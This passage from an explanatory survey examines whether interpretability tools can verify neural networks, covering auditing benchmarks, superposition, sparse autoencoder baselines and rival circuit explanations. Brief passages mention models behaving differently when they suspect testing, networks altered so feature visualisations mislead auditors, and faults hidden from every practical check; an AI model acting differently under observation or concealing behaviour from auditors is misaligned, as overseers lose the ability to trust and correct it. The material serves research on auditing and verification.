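The two kinds of study also set different tasks. AuditBench requires an agent to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the task in CHIVE is to judge whether a proposed cause of a known behaviour is correct. A tool could therefore help with discovery but be useless for judging causes. Supporters of natural language autoencoders recommend them mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor can then test by other means.

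Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are needed even for this, at least when the behaviour is already known. They described four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases to older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For the switch to foreign languages, Opus 4.1 named the malformed training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. For the rigged code tool, both models identified the cause every time. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result weakens the claim that the autoencoder found something an auditor would otherwise have missed.

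### What the negative result leaves open

The tools in the CHIVE test could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an intervention can come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to forecast. Their result is therefore not evidence against tools that intervene. AuditBench included steering, with mixed results. Vectors derived from prompts that elicit confessions were among the best activation-based tools, but honesty vectors were the worst of all the tools tested.

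The test also favoured behaviour with a clear cause, because the researchers kept cases in which a judge considered the mechanism concrete. The result was the same without these filters. Some of the remaining claims may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

An auditor who can edit the prompt and rerun the model has little reason to predict the result instead. A complete investigation with Opus 4.6 cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the target. Activation-reading tools matter more when no prompt edit changes only the factor being studied. For example, an auditor may want to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour, but making the prompt more realistic may change much else besides the suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result mainly as a warning about these harder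 cases, where an auditor has no experiment to show that a plausible description is wrong. The reward experiment on Opus 4.6 suggests a stricter procedure, in which the auditor uses the description to propose a cause, then changes the activation to see whether the output changes accordingly.

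## What it takes to understand a representation

The tools that put activations into words produced many plausible descriptions but did not help anyone judge what caused a behaviour. One could conclude that analysts do not yet understand latent representations, and that verification has to wait until they do. Whether this follows depends on what "understand" means. It can mean any of three demands on the units that an analyst names, whether these are neurons or directions:

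- **Single meaning:** each unit stands for one feature.
- **Completeness:** together, the units account for everything that affects the output.
- **Uniqueness:** no rival interpretation fits the evidence equally well.

A representation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For readout E, the analyst's names for joint narrowing and the tag were correct, but the list was incomplete because the readout also used the scanner.

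### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, as long as only a few features are active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) traces this hypothesis to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

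Suppose an encoder has two coordinates for three features of a knee X-ray: joint narrowing, the hospital's tag and a certain scanner. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart:

narrowing (1, 0), tag (−0.5, 0.87), scanner (−0.5, −0.87).

The latent representation z is the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of z with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with 0.

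| Features present | z | Narrowing reads | Tag reads | Scanner reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowing | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrowing and tag | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, each has a reading of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.25 still detects both. Detection fails only when all three are present, because their directions cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more features, since two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value.

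Both neurons are polysemantic here. The first responds to all three features, while the second becomes more active for a tag and less active for the scanner. An analyst who labelled the first neuron from the images that activate it most would call it "joint narrowing" and miss that a tag lowers its activation.

Superposition can also spoil an intervention even when the analyst has the right direction. An image of a narrowed joint from that scanner, with no tag, has z = (0.5, −0.87). Its dot product with the tag's direction is −1, so deleting that direction changes z to (0, 0), which erases the information about the narrowing and the scanner. If the diagnosis then changes, the analyst will wrongly attribute the change to the tag. Subtracting the component only when it is positive avoids this particular error.

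Some features may not have a single direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points to research on features that occupy several dimensions or interact with one another. A list of directions of any length would describe these features badly.

### Generated images that mislead

An analyst also has to find out what a unit means. One common method, *feature visualisation*, which DORA uses, generates images that activate the unit strongly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which such images are unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024).

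Researchers altered a network so that feature visualisation of one unit shows a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. They combined a unit that responds to feathers with one that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that tells photographs from generated images with 99.5% accuracy. The altered unit passes on the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for generated images, including those that feature visualisation produces. When the researchers scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method, which needs no classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

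Only someone who can alter the network can do this, such as a company that wants to hide something from an auditor. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks, which process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths. They proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if the analyst already knows a lot about the network, though they still consider it a useful tool. Bykov and colleagues avoided this weakness when they checked their neuron for Chinese characters, because they used real photographs.

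### Recovering known features

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for separating features in superposition, so they are the obvious way to get a complete list. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial representations:

1. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space with 100 dimensions, to serve as the true features.
2. They made each representation a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions.
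3. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the data.
4. For each true direction, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions for every input, recovered 43%.

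The recovered features were almost all common ones. At the frequencies used in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. This bias is bad for verification because a tag that appears on one X-ray in a thousand would probably be missed, even though it could determine the diagnosis for those patients.

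When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK differs only in limiting the number of active directions across a whole batch instead of for each input. It explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. An auditor could not have told from the variance explained that BatchTopK had missed nearly all the features.

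The artificial features also occurred independently of one another. Real features do not, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make recovery harder.

### Comparing with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted one part at random. If the usual scores showed that an autoencoder had found real features, these versions should do much worse. The results for BatchTopK, with about 160 active directions per token, were:

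| Version | Variance explained | Probe using one direction | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions start at random and can turn by up to 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe predicts a feature, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most useful direction. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score tests whether an analyst can change one fact in the model without changing others, for example so that its outputs put Paris in Japan but still describe Parisians as speaking French.

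The interpretability test used two language models. One described each direction based on texts that strongly activate it, and the other used that description to predict which of 100 texts activate the direction. Random guessing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87.

Each near-tie is between the trained autoencoder and whichever baseline did best on that score, so it needs careful interpretation. For interpretability and editing, the best baseline was the one whose directions could turn. This baseline can learn a good deal, because a direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it was originally unrelated to. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55.

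The probing result is more damaging, because directions fixed at random scored within 0.03 of the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of directions, since among 73,728 some will correlate with almost any feature by chance. The gap was wider at a later layer of the same model, where the trained directions scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.76. The editing test was uninformative at that layer, because every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

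Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. An auditor can use the same baselines and should give more weight to the gap between the scores of the trained and random versions than to the trained score alone.

### Vision autoencoders

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues reported a similar gap between copying a representation and understanding it. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on all 27 combinations of autoencoder type, three image encoders and three collections of photographs. Each autoencoder explained at least 89% of the variance.

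To test whether the directions meant anything to a reader, the team did the following:

1. One model wrote a caption for each square of a four-by-four grid on every image.
2. A language model read the captions of five strongly activating images, together with the activations, and proposed what the direction responds to.
3. The same language model used this proposal to predict the direction's activations on ten other images, five of them chosen at random.
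4. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and real activations.

The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across combinations. Shuffling the captions in one setup reduced it from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carried useful information.

Which autoencoder was best also depended on the measure of interpretability. One existing measure uses the similarity of the images that activate a direction. The autoencoder with the highest similarity score (0.106) had a correlation of 0.16 in the prediction test, while the one with the highest correlation (0.43) had a similarity score of 0.001. An auditor could make either autoencoder look better by choosing which one of these measures to report.

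Captions lose visual detail, so some of the low correlations may be due to poor captions rather than meaningless directions. The comparison with human judgement is also limited. In a survey of 16 people about two directions, the language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 across 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

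Even if every unit had a clear label and nothing was missing, another set of labels might fit just as well. In the original toy collection, where the tag always matches the joint, an analyst could call z1 "tag" and claim that readout B diagnoses arthritis from the tag. To test this, the analyst copies z1 from the tagged arthritic knee into the untagged healthy one. B's score rises from −1 to 1, and copying in the other direction lowers it from 1 to −1, both as predicted. The correct label, "joint narrowing", passes the same tests.

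Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and reported whether two binary inputs differ, as in "the tag and the joint disagree". They tried two standard ways of explaining it:

- **Starting from the network:** they looked for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then worked out which logical operation each of its neurons could be performing. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
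- **Starting from an algorithm:** they wrote down a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when patched. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Most of these explanations are incompatible because they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different neurons. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from the network and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from an algorithm. Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

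Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of rival explanations, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because training on more tasks leaves a network less spare capacity. Large networks might therefore have fewer rival explanations than their size suggests, but nobody has shown this. A bigger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

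*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of how rival explanations arise. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If an analyst deletes either neuron, the network still gives the right answers through the other. The explanations "it uses A", "it uses B" and "it uses both" therefore all reproduce the outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

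Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If the analyst sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but "it uses B" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "it uses A" in the same way, which leaves only "it uses both". In a larger network, the analyst would not know in advance which interventions will do this.

### Mappings that fit any network

More interventions help only if the analyst limits how they relate to the explanation. In an ordinary patch, the analyst copies a direction from one representation to another. A more general method first applies a reversible function φ to both representations, copies some of the resulting coordinates and then reverses φ:

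z' = φ⁻¹(s),

where s is φ(z) with some of its coordinates replaced by those of φ(z_source). Distributed alignment search, in its usual form, allows φ only to rotate the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function.

They proved that some φ then makes any algorithm fit any network perfectly, as long as the two give the same answers. The proof also assumes that no two inputs share a latent representation, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, φ can work like a lookup table that identifies each representation and maps each patched combination to a vector that produces the desired output.

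In experiments, flexible mappings made the algorithm fit networks that could not do the task. In the Mary and John task, a language model has to name the person who receives something. The two smallest models tested never learned to do this. With a flexible φ, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, measured by how often a patch had the predicted effect. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most flexible mapping the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly throughout training.

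Where a feature appears to be in a network can also depend on how flexible the mapping is. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, rotations fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With a flexible mapping φ, this difference disappeared.

Two findings are reasons not to read too much into the theorem. The mapping φ failed when the people's names in the test sentences were not among those used to fit it. Rotations also followed the model's real ability more closely, fitting almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify a preference for linear mappings in general. Rotations sometimes fitted better than the model performed, which suggests that they can learn part of the task too.

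### What untrained networks reveal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper compares this to an AI interpretability analysis that finds a mechanism in a network with random weights.

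It recommends repeating every analysis on B random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With B = 100, the lowest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applies this to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment of film reviews:** every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than random versions of BERT.
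- **Parts of speech:** only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.
- **Locations of places:** the word vectors that enter the language model Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while trained layers raised it slightly.

The trained networks may still contain the information despite these results, because much of it is already in the words and random layers preserve it. Like the comparison with Glocker and colleagues' untrained encoder, this one tests whether *training* produced a feature, not whether the readout relies on it.

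### Same outputs, different organisation

Two networks can also give the same outputs but organise their representations differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*, which split up information that belongs together (fracture) and let parts that should be independent influence each other (entanglement). *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on this hypothesis, adds that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

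One encoder might store joint narrowing in a single coordinate, while another uses one coordinate for left knees and a second for right knees. If the second encoder's readout adds its two coordinates, both networks give the same diagnosis for every X-ray. Setting the first coordinate to 0 removes the information about narrowing for every knee in the first network, but only for left knees in the second. An analyst who tested the second network only on left knees would wrongly conclude that one coordinate holds the feature for all patients.

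This matters when training continues or someone edits the network, because a correction to the left-knee coordinate would leave right knees unchanged. It also means that two networks with identical test results may not both pass the same audit.

### Does verification need understanding?

One could combine these results into an argument against verifying any large network through its latent representation:

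1. Verifying a network this way requires understanding its latent representation.
2. Understanding requires single meaning, completeness and uniqueness.
3. Current methods do not meet these demands for large networks.
4. Therefore, nobody can currently verify a large network this way.

The claim about current methods is mostly right. The exact counts come from tiny networks and artificial data, so they are weak evidence of how many features or rival explanations a large network has. But nobody has shown that the problems disappear in larger networks, and the baselines for sparse autoencoders come from real language models.

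The claim that verification requires understanding is much weaker. An analyst can test the contract "Adding or removing the tag never changes the diagnosis" by editing X-rays and comparing the outputs, without knowing what any neuron means. An analyst can also judge an explanation by whether it predicts the results of new interventions. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic view, in which several explanations can be acceptable if they all predict well. They compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

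Prediction is a good standard only if the tests could expose a wrong explanation. The claim that B uses the tag predicts every result in the original toy collection but fails on a tagged healthy knee. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping also failed on new names. The tests should therefore include inputs unlike those used to find the explanation, and the explanation should predict better than one fitted to a random network.

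Partial understanding is also enough to find a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that a classifier used the padding around photographs of aeroplanes, without having to explain the rest of the network. The model violates the contract if a tag changes a diagnosis, whether through neuron A, neuron B or both. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that interpretability methods can reveal serious failures.

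Requiring a unique explanation is too strict for the same reason. A verifier needs to rule out only the rival explanations that disagree about something in the contract. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. A buyer who cares only about the filings' weight does not need to test them with a magnet.

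Joshi and colleagues also set out which claims each kind of evidence can support, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | An analyst can decode refusal at this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes refusal | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
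| A specific change would have caused refusal for one prompt | The claim about that prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

If a network has no randomness, an analyst can rerun a single prompt with changed activations and see what happens, although some researchers consider claims about single prompts largely unverifiable without controlled data. It is hard to know whether the edit changed only the feature in question.

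Causal assumptions can narrow an equivalence class further. Joshi and colleagues describe the *sparse shift autoencoder*, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few features. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the features that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the autoencoder cannot separate them, just as a probe cannot separate the tag from the joint in the original toy collection. Confidence in such a guarantee therefore depends on the evidence that its assumptions hold for the network and the inputs it will receive.

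Completeness is much harder to do without. An analyst who wants to approve a model, rather than find a fault in it, has to claim that no unlisted feature matters, and correct predictions about the listed features do not support that claim. In the tests with known features, autoencoders that explained 71% of the variance missed more than 90% of the features, so a good overall score can hide large gaps. Theoretical work suggests that someone who controls training may be able to hide a fault from every practical check, including those that do not use latent representations.

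An analyst with an incomplete account of a representation can still bound the network's output by assuming the worst about whatever the account leaves out, as Gross and colleagues did in their proofs about small transformers. The analyst then needs to know only how far the unexplained part could move the output, not what it means. This is easy to calculate for any given input when the readout is a single weighted sum, but for deeper readouts the bounds quickly become too loose to be useful.
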